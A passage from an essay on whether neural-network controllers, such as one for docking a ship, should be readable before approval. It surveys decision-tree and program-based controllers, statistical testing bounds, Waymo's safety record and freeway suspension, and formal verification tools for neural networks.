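Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because it is easier to prove things about them, and didn't try to make them readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it is always possible to list the rules behind one action of a VIPER tree, but that a person cannot work through a deep tree. The same paper classes VIPER as a method for choosing from a fixed set of actions. The half-cheetah tree produces continuous commands, but finding the worst action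 is harder when thrusters can take any force or angle.

In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree copied from a neural network controlled the paddle. A proof tool found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle wavered and could miss it. The researchers found the part of the tree responsible and fixed it by adding one question at the top, which nobody could do to the docking network. The original Pong network did not fail in that case, so the copying had introduced the fault.

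Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided copying by training a tree directly. Ordinary trees are hard to train by trial and error because a yes-or-no question cannot change gradually. Silva and colleagues replaced each question with a number between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·*x* − φ)))

Here *x* is the list of inputs, β holds a weight for each, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharply the answer changes between yes and no. The tree blends its two branches in this proportion. After training, the program keeps only the input with the largest weight in each question and makes the answer yes or no again.

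This last step makes the tree readable, but it can worsen its performance. In a simulated moon landing, the blended tree scored 97.9 and a neural network scored 87.7, but the final tree scored −88.

In another task, two drones had to follow spreading wildfires. The final tree did better than the network. Reading the tree showed that it checked how far the fires were to the north and west and never sent the drones south or east. That worked because every simulated fire spread from southeast to northwest. The tree would fail on a fire spreading the other way, and a test in the same simulator could not show this. For an approver, this is probably the best argument for readable controllers in any of these studies.

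### Searching for a short program

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) looked for a controller in the form of a short program. The controller had to drive a simulated racing car, using 29 sensors to set the steering and acceleration.

The engineers first write a sketch, a grammar that limits what the program may look like. This one allowed PID controllers like the ones that kept the ferry on its path, with "if" conditions for switching between them. The search then fills in the conditions and gains. It trains a neural network to drive, lists short programs that fit the sketch, and adjusts their numbers until their commands are close to the network's. It then runs the best program for a lap, gets the network's commands for the situations that came up, and continues from there until the program stops improving.

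One resulting program for acceleration aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on a scale from 0 to 1) if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. Its gains are 3.97 for the present error, 0.01 for the accumulated error and 48.79 for the rate of change. The program uses two of the 29 sensors.

Much of this came from the engineers. Without the sketch, the search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a lap. When the researchers kept the sketch but removed the "if" conditions, leaving ordinary PID control, the car lost only 0.04 seconds a lap on the easier track and about six seconds on the harder one.

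The programs were slower than the network, by 13% on the easier track and 45% on the harder one. But they completed all four tracks that were not used in training, while the network crashed on every one. This seemed to show that readable controllers work better in new conditions.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded on new tracks because they drove slowly. They halved the reward for forward speed and trained new networks. On the easier training track, 13 of 30 networks learned to finish, and of those, 76% and 69% also completed the two corresponding new tracks. On the harder one, only 4 of 15 learned to finish, but all four also completed both new tracks. Slower driving therefore explains much of the difference, and a developer can get it by changing the reward.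 It is still a drawback that fewer than half of the networks learned to complete their training track.

Rajabpour and colleagues also compared the two approaches on getting a car out of a tight parking space. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. But the average success rate was 16% for programs and 18% for networks, too low for either to be useful.

Newer methods need less help from engineers. In the same study, a language model wrote and revised Python programs to solve a sparse maze. After 21 rounds it arrived at breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works on a maze of any size, while a neural network with memory mostly failed even on the small mazes used for training. This was a single run on a planning problem, and the algorithm relies on the searcher being able to jump between distant squares, so the result is weak evidence about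 controlling thrusters.

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, used SHAP scores to turn networks into formulas. They calculated the scores for states from 100 cart-pole runs, grouped the states by action, and fitted a line to the states on the boundary between the groups. For one network the result was

−0.5*x* − 0.687*v* − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018

where *x* and *v* are the cart's position and speed, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and rate of turn. The sign of the total decides whether to push the cart left or right. The formulas performed about as well as the networks and more consistently. They also make the networks easy to compare: another network's formula gave the cart's position a weight of only 0.193. Cart-pole has just two actions, though, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that readable models often perform worse.

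### Training a very small network

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) keeps the neural network but makes it tiny. Its controller uses 19 neurons and 253 connections to turn 32 input features into steering commands for a car.

The design borrows from the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, in which about 90% of the possible connections are absent. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes signals passing from sensory neurons through intermediate and command neurons to motor neurons, with loops between the middle two groups. A differential equation governs each neuron, so its response depends on earlier signals. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner (2018) presented an earlier version that reused the worm's reflex for backing away from a tap and was trained in simulation to park a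 real rover.

MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* presents the driving network as simple enough for people to understand. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said the team could identify what every cell does in any driving decision, and that the network focused on the kerb and the horizon.

The second observation is reassuring but limited, because knowing where a network looks does not explain how it uses what is there. Rudin shows an image classifier for which the regions highlighted to explain the label "Siberian husky" look almost the same as those for "transverse flute". Identifying each cell's role goes further, but 19 cells with memory and loops are still harder to follow than a PID controller with three gains.

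### Whether small means readable

Some recent controllers are small for reasons other than readability. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) designed the networks in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* to fit on cheap microcontrollers. Each network takes up 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes and has two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units, with about 20 to 1,600 weights and biases in total. The networks balance a cart-pole or set the four rotor thrusts of a quadrotor. A network with four units in each hidden layer, and 92 weights and biases in total, could fly the simulated quadrotor within its safety limits at 100 commands a second. Cao and colleagues do not claim that anyone can read these networks.

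The smallest network, for cart-pole, is a borderline case. Its units pass their totals through a function called tanh, which leaves small values almost unchanged and flattens large ones. While the pole is nearly upright and the totals stay small, the whole network behaves like one weighted sum of four inputs, much like the formula that Li and colleagues extracted. As the pole tips further and the situation becomes dangerous, the flattening makes the effect of each input depend on the others, so a weighted sum no longer describes the network well. For the network with 1,600 numbers, even this simple description has to cover 12 inputs and four outputs.

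To test readability, Silva and colleagues gave 15 participants a tree, a list of rules and a small network for cart-pole and asked them to work out the action in five situations. Participants needed significantly less time with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated them as easier to use. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier, and participants who saw the full network afterwards said they would have given up.

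The number of weights is a poor measure of how readable a controller is. Readability depends more on whether each step uses few inputs, whether those inputs have names, and whether a reader can ignore the parts that do not apply. Rudin notes that a large set of rules can still give a short reason for each decision. In the 312-leaf docking tree, for example, only one leaf applies at a time. An investigator studying three seconds of thrust would need to read only the leaves that applied then, but an approver has to consider every leaf.

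A readable part also doesn't make the whole controller safe. Cao and colleagues also added a small network's corrections to a fixed linear controller. In simulation, the combination met the safety limits more often than the small network alone. On the real quadrotor, it crashed at both control rates, while the small network alone completed the course. The researchers attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which relied on an inaccurate model of the aircraft.

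### Cameras

Trees and short programs are readable only if their inputs have names that people understand. A test such as "is pixel 40,112 brighter than 0.6?" means nothing to a reader. VIPER's Pong tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, and Verma and colleagues used only numerical sensors. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, recent work on readable policies for video games usually relies on a deep network to first find the objects in the image.

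The small driving network has the same arrangement. Its 32 input features come from an image-processing convolutional network, and nobody has named them. Yuan (2020) reported on the technology site Synced that the full system was 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional rival, but the famous 19 neurons are only the last part of that system.

With camera input, the approach therefore works only for the control step, but that can still be worthwhile. If a docking system measures the distance to the quay with one program and sets the thrusters with another, an investigator can check whether a bad command came from a wrong distance or a wrong rule. Bastani and colleagues consider named inputs a reasonable requirement for safety-critical systems, because proofs usually need them anyway. A robot that turns camera images directly into joint positions, like Figure's humanoid, has no separate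 control step unless its designers build one in.

### How much performance readability costs

The main objection is that readable controllers perform worse. The table compares readable controllers with neural networks on the same tasks. Higher scores are better, except for lap times.

| Task | Readable controller | Its result | Network's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3-node tree (Bastani and colleagues) | 200 | 200 |
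| Cart-pole | Tree (Silva and colleagues) | 499.5 | 500 |
| Pong | 769-node tree (Bastani and colleagues) | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757-node tree (Bastani and colleagues) | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Wildfire tracking | Tree (Silva and colleagues) | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| Moon landing | Tree (Silva and colleagues) | −88 | 87.7 |
| Racing, easier track | Program (Verma and colleagues) | 1 min 2 s | 54 s |
| Racing, harder track | Program (Verma and colleagues) | 2 min 39 s | 1 min 50 s |

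Small trees match or beat the network on cart-pole and wildfire tracking, which have few inputs and few possible actions. The half-cheetah needs continuous commands to several joints, and there the tree came within about 4% of the network's performance only when it was too large to read. Docking is more like the half-cheetah than cart-pole. Carbone found a similar trade-off with a network that steers a ship along a path. A linear model tree could replace the network with slightly worse performance, and deeper trees copied the network better but were less transparent.

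A study on a real boat seems to show a larger loss of accuracy from choosing a conventional controller over a network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Tracking Control of an Autonomous Surface Vessel*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2023) trained a network to keep a 15-kilogram boat with four thrusters on a moving target path, and compared it with conventional model predictive control. In simulated wind, waves and current, the network's average error was 6.8 centimetres, 53% lower than the conventional controller's 14.6. In the Charles River the errors grew to 14.1 and 21.9 centimetres, and the network's advantage shrank to 35.5%. The network's commands were also rougher in the river, and its energy use, estimated from thrust, was 36% higher than the conventional controller's, although it had been slightly lower in simulation.

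This is evidence against one conventional controller, not against readable controllers in general. The researchers trained the network on wave-shaped paths and report results for a wave-shaped path. Kunapuli and colleagues warned about this kind of advantage. Neither their fairer drone comparison nor Jiang and colleagues' boat trials found much difference between learned and conventional controllers.

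To settle the question for docking, researchers would need to compare a network, a VIPER-style tree, a short program and a well-tuned conventional system, using the same inputs, objective, simulator and tuning time. They would have to limit the size of the readable controllers in advance to what engineers can trace, because otherwise a tree could always perform better by adding leaves. Each method would need many training runs, followed by tests in unfamiliar harbours and winds and then on the water. Researchers should count hard contacts with the quay and failed training runs as well as average error, since a controller that docks a little less smoothly may still be just as safe. If a readable controller did equally well, Rudin's rule would exclude the network. If none did, an approver would at least know how much performance would be lost by choosing a readable one. Even Rudin's weaker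 rule, which only requires developers to report how the readable alternatives performed, would produce much of this evidence.

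## The view that tested behaviour is enough

Port authorities let people berth ships without knowing how their brains work. A ship's master, or the harbour pilot who comes aboard to guide the ship in, earns a licence through training, time at sea and examinations. Inspecting a candidate's neurons would not show an examiner whether the candidate can dock a ship. People who think testing is enough would likewise test the docking network thoroughly, count how often it fails, and approve it if it fails rarely enough.

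They need not think that explanations are worthless, only that a network with a good enough record can go to sea without one.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher London made a well-known version of this argument about medicine in 2019. According to Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and that after half a century of using lithium, nobody is sure why it stabilises mood. Doctors rely on such drugs because they have evidence, ideally from randomised trials, that patients who take them get better. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Grote (2023), in *The Allure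 of Simplicity*, calls this a consistency argument, because it holds that anyone who accepts drugs on trial evidence should accept machine learning models on the same kind of evidence.

Buijsman objects that a drug does not decide anything. The doctor decides, and can give reasons, including the trial results. The docking network is a bit like both the drug and the doctor. For an authority deciding whether to approve it, the network is like a drug, and a long record of good dockings is a reason to do so. But the network also chooses new thruster commands at every step, replacing the pilot, and the officer on the bridge cannot tell from a good average whether the current command is one of the rare bad ones.

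Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they can often reach without it. One such goal is resolving a disagreement between a person and a network. Knowing which inputs each relies on helps, and Krishnan notes that tests can establish this without anyone tracing the network's calculations. An engineer could vary the docking network's distance to the quay, hold the other inputs fixed and see whether the thrust changes. Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. A list of the units active inside the network would explain its command as a brain scan explains a pilot's order, but neither would show that the command or order was right. The paper does not reject interpretability altogether. Pedeferri's 2021 summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan as making no "decisive case" for abandoning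 the concept.

Buijsman expects Krishnan to answer the worry about single commands by proposing a separate alarm that detects when the ship's state is unlike anything in the training data. Such alarms exist, but they cannot separate the unusual states that a network handles well from those it handles badly. Buijsman thinks understanding the network might help with this, and suspects that it is partly an empirical question whether people with an explanation spot more mistakes.

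Robbins, whom Buijsman also discusses, argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which reasons are good, and that such a person could write those reasons into an ordinary program. Buijsman answers that people can often judge decisions, such as another driver's, without being able to write down rules for them. Engineers have written rules for docking, however, and the ferry in Trondheim used them to berth. If Robbins is right about docking, the argument supports using the conventional controller rather than the neural network.

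Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further than London or Krishnan by arguing that interaction with a black box is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while interpretability is neither. Other supporters say that insisting on interpretable medical AI reduces accuracy and may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, apply that phrase instead to the preference for accurate black boxes. For controllers, the objection to requiring interpretability holds only where the network performs better than the readable alternative, and the fairer comparisons on drones and boats found little difference.

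### Why people are easier to license

An examiner sees a candidate handle a few dozen situations at most and infers how they would handle the rest, because people are alike in ways the examiner knows well. People get tired, distracted, drunk or overconfident, which is why shipping has rules on rest and alcohol. A network has none of these weaknesses but may have others that nobody has thought of. Verma and colleagues' racing networks, for example, drove well in training but crashed on every new track, which an examiner would not expect of a human driver.

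Also, a fault in a network is present on every ship that runs the same version, whereas a pilot's bad habit endangers only the ships that pilot handles.

People can also give reasons, and in many countries candidates for a master's licence must do so in an oral examination, where they say what they would do and why. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that human brains are black boxes too and that people explain their decisions after the fact, so a master's account of a collision may be sincere but wrong. It is still useful because an investigator can compare it with the radar recording and other witnesses' accounts. The network has a different advantage. Unlike a pilot, it can be reset to exactly the same state many times, so engineers can change one input at a time.

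This doesn't rule out approval by testing, but a network needs many more tests than a pilot does because an examiner can infer much less from each one.

### How many clean dockings are enough

Suppose that the controller fails in a fraction *p* of all dockings and that each docking is independent of the others. The probability of *N* dockings in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

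(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*.

An operator therefore needs about 30,000 dockings without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the controller fails in no more than one docking in 10,000. At 20 dockings a day, a busy schedule for a small ferry, this takes about four years. If the controller fails once, the operator needs about 47,000 dockings in total.

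A controller also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 20,000 dockings, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. One that fails once in 100,000 still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once during the test.

Lower failure rates take more testing to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which the target can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli argued that running several separately written programs side by side does not avoid the problem, because showing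 that the programs fail independently would also require an infeasible amount of testing.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would show the same for injuries. Road testing can thus provide good evidence about frequent, minor failures long before it provides any about rare, serious ones.

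### What an update or a new harbour does to the count

The 3/*N* rule assumes that the controller stays the same, so strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero. An operator who updates the network every month collects about 600 dockings per version, which is only enough to show that the failure rate is below one in 200.

Engineers can avoid starting again after an update if they have reason to think it leaves most of the behaviour unchanged. With a conventional program, they can point to the lines they changed and work out which functions depend on them. Retraining the network, however, may change all 165,600 of its weights. The engineers can rerun their old simulated tests on the new version, and some training methods include a statistical check of this kind, but neither makes the four years at sea count as evidence about the new version. Engineers who rely on behaviour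 alone have to repeat that work, even in cases where understanding the controller would have let them keep part of the old evidence. This seems to me a real disadvantage of the testing view, and its supporters rarely consider it.

A new harbour raises a similar problem, because the failure rate applies to a particular mix of berths, winds and traffic. So 30,000 summer dockings in Trondheim do not establish the failure rate for winter dockings in Bergen. They count as evidence there only if the two harbours are alike in the ways that affect the network, which are hard to identify without knowing what the network relies on.

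Even in one harbour, dockings are not fully independent, because twenty dockings on the same day share the weather, the sensor calibration and the state of the hull. If the day's conditions alone determined whether dockings succeeded, four years would provide about 1,500 trials instead of 30,000, and the bound would be one bad day in 500. A fleet of 20 ferries could complete 30,000 dockings in 75 days, but all of them would fall within one season.

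### Scenario tests in simulation

Simulation makes more trials possible, and maritime testers use it mostly to set up difficult situations. DNV, a classification society (a company that checks ships against technical standards), has a set of 55 benchmark traffic scenarios. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that Robosys ran its navigation software through them at MARIN, the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands. The scenarios include head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more ships, and the return to the planned route afterwards. MARIN also tested the software in dense traffic based on real ships' position reports, around fishing vessels, near the shore and in randomly generated encounters. It scored the software on safety, predictability and compliance with the collision rules.

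The article gives no scores and does not specify whether a learned controller makes the software's decisions. MARIN is still developing the testbed, which is meant to validate collision-avoidance systems once mature.

Passing all 55 scenarios would not put a bound of 3/55 on the failure rate, because the scenarios are not a random sample of what happens at sea. They do give every system the same test, and testers can see at once if a system turns the wrong way in a simple crossing. But they cover only traffic, so the docking network would need a different set, with gusts, currents, failed thrusters and badly placed boats.

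Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), who work at DNV, discuss in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* how testers at organisations like theirs come to trust a system. Independent testers may treat the system as a black box. In the automated method the paper describes, one program sets up an encounter, a simulator runs it, and another program evaluates the outcome. A search then uses the results to create new encounters like those the system handled badly.

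This search should find faults faster than random trials would. But because it targets hard cases, the share of its tests that end in failure is not the failure rate at sea. Testers have to judge when they have tested enough. Vasanthan and colleagues describe the possible situations as a long tail, from those a ship will meet within months to those that occur once in a hundred years, with a point along it where the remaining risk is acceptable. That point is hard to locate by comparison with human navigators, because nobody has a clear measure of how safely they perform. The collision rules don't define it either, since terms such as "ample time" and "good seamanship" are hard to turn into a pass mark.

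Vasanthan and colleagues expect human testers to supplement the automatic scores with spot checks, known problem areas and situations from past collisions. Testers thereby build a mental model of what the system can do and where it fails. This is a form of understanding, though it comes from watching the system rather than examining its internals. The paper is a discussion with no experiment, so it doesn't show how accurate these mental models are. Researchers could test their accuracy by asking testers to predict what a system will do in new encounters.

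The same paper notes that European rules on marine equipment require manufacturers to consider design changes but do not explicitly require new software tests after an update, even though its effect on the whole system is hard to predict.

### Tests on the water

Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, show what a simulator can miss. They trained a network to steer a 36-kilogram catamaran with two thrusters over floating waste and catch it in a net. During training, they randomly varied the boat's drag, centre of mass and thruster strength. They tested the network in a second simulator with its own physics, using 399 combinations of distance, direction and starting speed for each condition. The network reached the target almost every time, while the success rate of a conventional model predictive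 controller fell sharply as the researchers moved the centre of mass to one side.

On the water, they fixed a 4-kilogram weight to the right side of the boat and towed a net of bottles off-centre.

| Average per run | Network, normal | Network, disturbed | Conventional, normal | Conventional, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per metre to the target | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Extra distance travelled (metres) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
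| Thruster effort per metre | 28.6 | 36.2 | 33.5 | 36.5 |

The network was still faster and kept a straighter course, but its thruster effort rose by 27%, compared with 9% for the conventional controller. The difference between the two controllers, which had been large in the simulator, was now modest.

The field tests also exposed a fault. When the target was close and far off to one side, the boat had to turn almost on the spot, and the network kept overshooting, much more than it had in simulation. Batista and colleagues could not tell at first whether drag, the boat's inertia or the thrusters were to blame. Then they heard the propellers lag behind manual commands, connected an oscilloscope, and found that a microcontroller limited how quickly the thrust could change. Going from full reverse to full forward took about two seconds, a delay missing from the simulator. The conventional controller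 coped by turning more slowly or by reversing.

This is good evidence for testing in one respect, because the researchers found the fault and its cause without reading the network's weights. Attribution to the network's six inputs could not have identified the microcontroller, because it is not one of them. But the near-100% success rate in simulation had given no sign of the fault, and neither had the second simulator. Thirty thousand simulated dockings would be easy to run, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated ship.

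Testing can also show where a controller stops performing well, which helps an approver set limits on its use. Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris (2024), in *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships*, trained a network to steer a simulated container ship around an obstacle using a noisy laser sensor. In tests, its decisions stayed robust up to 132% of the highest noise level used in training, compared with 76% for a version that did not receive the noise level as an input. An operator could measure the noise and slow the ship or hand over control when it exceeds such a limit. The study used a single stationary obstacle, so these figures are not limits for a real harbour.

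### Waymo's record

No learned ship controller has a record anywhere near the size of Waymo's. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271 million miles without a driver when it published new safety figures in September 2026. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company counted 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

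A difference that large is not due to chance, but it could be partly due to the comparison. The human figure is an estimate for similar driving, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, advises caution about the method. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a difference, with 68% fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

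This is strong evidence that a complex driving system can be safer on average than human drivers even if the public does not understand its software. It is weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo has now driven roughly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their figure assumes that nobody dies over that distance and that the software stays the same. The record also covers the whole system, including sensors, maps and conventional code, so it does not show that a single network turning sensor data into steering would do as well.

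The good average did not extend to every kind of road. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after several cars drove onto closed sections. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents at construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. Waymo said that its cars passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. That is about one incident in 47,000 passes. But the daily figure presumably includes city streets, so the rate on freeways must have been higher.

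Waymo changed its software and began to resume freeway rides on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, after three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and a separate incident had involved Highway Patrol vehicles. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) adds that the department considered the cars an imminent hazard, and that the problem had persisted despite the corrective steps taken after May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but its cars kept running on city streets.

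The suspension is consistent with the 82%, because a car that drives into a closure without hurting anyone is not counted as an injury crash, however dangerous it is for the road workers. But the suspension does show that a system with a very large record can still have a specific, recurring fault, even after an update meant to remove it. The department did not need an explanation of the software to see the danger and act on it.

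The department may find it harder to decide from behaviour alone whether to lift the ban. It wants Waymo to show that it has taken effective corrective action, and Waymo had already resumed once after a fix that failed. Another few months without an incident would look much like the months before November. If the department knew why the cars entered the closures, and why the earlier fix failed, it would know which situations to test next.

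## The view that proofs and runtime guards can replace understanding

The European Space Agency's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) points out, for spacecraft, that tests cover only the cases somebody tried. Engineers usually test a neural controller by simulating it from many random starting points, which leaves the states between those points untested. A proof can cover every state within a stated range. If engineers can prove that the docking network never pushes the ship too hard towards the quay in that range, the reasons for its commands matter less. Where they cannot prove enough about the network, they can add a simpler system that monitors it and takes over before the ship gets into a state it cannot escape.

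People who hold this view accept that the network is a black box. They need a precise statement of what must never happen, a model of how the ship moves, and a method for checking the model against that statement.

### Proving a limit on one command

Most current methods build on bound propagation. The tool takes a range for each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. Consider a tiny network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

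*y* = ReLU(2*x*) − ReLU(*x* + 1)

ReLU is the function max(0, …), which the docking network also uses. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the first unit's value lies between 0 and 2, and the second's between 1 and 2. The smallest difference these ranges allow is 0 − 2 = −2 and the largest is 2 − 1 = 1, so *y* must lie between −2 and 1.

These bounds are correct but loose. Neither sum is negative here, so *y* = 2*x* − (*x* + 1) = *x* − 1, and its true range is −1 to 0. The crude lower bound is too low because it combines the first unit's value at *x* = 0 with the second's at *x* = 1, and *x* can't have both values at once.

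One remedy is to split the input range. For *x* between 0 and 0.25, the same arithmetic gives −1.25 to −0.5. Each later quarter gives a range 0.25 higher than the one before, so together the four show that *y* lies between −1.25 and 0.25. With *n* equal pieces, the bounds are −1 − 1/*n* and 1/*n*. Four pieces are enough to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.3, and ten to prove that it never exceeds 0.1. No number of pieces proves that *y* never exceeds 0, although this is true, so a failed proof does not show that a network is unsafe.

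Another remedy is to carry formulas in *x* through the network instead of numbers. The formulas for the two units then cancel to *x* − 1, which gives the exact range. If a unit's sum could be either positive or negative, the tool encloses its output between two straight lines. If the resulting bounds are still too loose, the tool checks the cases where the unit is on and off separately. Researchers call this combination of bounds and case splits "branch and bound".

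Splitting soon requires a lot of computation. Dividing the range of every docking-network input except the yes-or-no contact flag into four produces 65,536 boxes. The network's 800 hidden units can be on or off in 2⁸⁰⁰ combinations, so a tool can succeed only if the bounds rule out almost all of them.

### The aircraft networks of 2017

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that proofs were possible for networks of practical interest. They checked a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks, each with five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 hidden units in six layers. Each network scored five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks replaced a 2-gigabyte table and took up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification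 work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out faults between the tested points.

Reluplex searches for an input that would violate the property by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. It lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, then corrects them one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after correcting it five times. If the search rules out every case, the property holds.

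Katz and colleagues proved for 42 networks that, in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict". They also proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, but their program ran out of time on the other four. Checking this one property took about 110 hours of computing. For another property, the program found an input for which a network's advice did not match the original table. Simulations had also shown this fault, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

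All these results concern one piece of advice at a time. They do not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

### From one command to a whole docking

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes open-loop verification, which checks a network's output in isolation, from closed-loop verification, which checks how a system controlled by the network behaves over time. Safe docking is a closed-loop property, because each command changes the state on which the network bases its next command.

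The usual closed-loop method is reachability analysis, which Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. The analysis starts with a box that contains every state the ship may start in. It bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in that box, uses a model of the ship to bound where those commands could take it, and draws a new box around the result. It then repeats these steps from the new box. If neither the boxes nor the movements between them include an unsafe state, the ship is safe for the period analysed.

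But each box includes some states the ship cannot reach, and the next step is calculated as if the ship could reach them. Suppose that once a second a controller sets the ship's speed towards the quay, in metres a second, to a tenth of its distance from the quay in metres. A ship 10 metres away moves 1 metre in the next second, and a ship 12 metres away moves 1.2 metres. So a ship that starts between 10 and 12 metres away will be between 9 and 10.8 metres away after one second.

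A tool that keeps separate ranges for distance and speed loses the fact that a ship further out is also moving faster. It subtracts the highest speed from the shortest distance and the lowest speed from the longest, and gets 8.8 to 11 metres. From then on, the width of the true range shrinks by 10% every second, while the width of the computed range grows by 10%. After twelve seconds, the real ship is about 3 metres from the quay, wherever it started. The computed range runs from just inside the quay wall to more than 6 metres away, so the proof fails even though the controller is safe. Better tools carry formulas that link distance to speed, which slows this growth but does not always stop it.

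Engineers can sometimes prove safety without following the ship through time. They look for a set of safe states in which the controller's next command always keeps the ship within the set. If they find one, checking a single step proves that a ship starting in the set stays safe for as long as the controller runs. Such a set is hard to find, especially for a system with many state variables.

### What the tools could prove by late 2026

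Open-loop tools have improved a lot since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proof or counterexample. The largest network had 138 million parameters, compared with about 166,000 in the docking network. The best tools ran bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

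Verification tools can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave none, although its makers wrote it in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce a checkable proof of any property they report as true.

Closed-loop verification is much less advanced. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on twelve control problems. The networks had at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and twelve inputs, and the set of solved problems had hardly changed since 2025.

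| Simulated task | State variables | Time covered | Commands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it safe |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Two tools proved it; a third did so only for starting ranges 100 times narrower |
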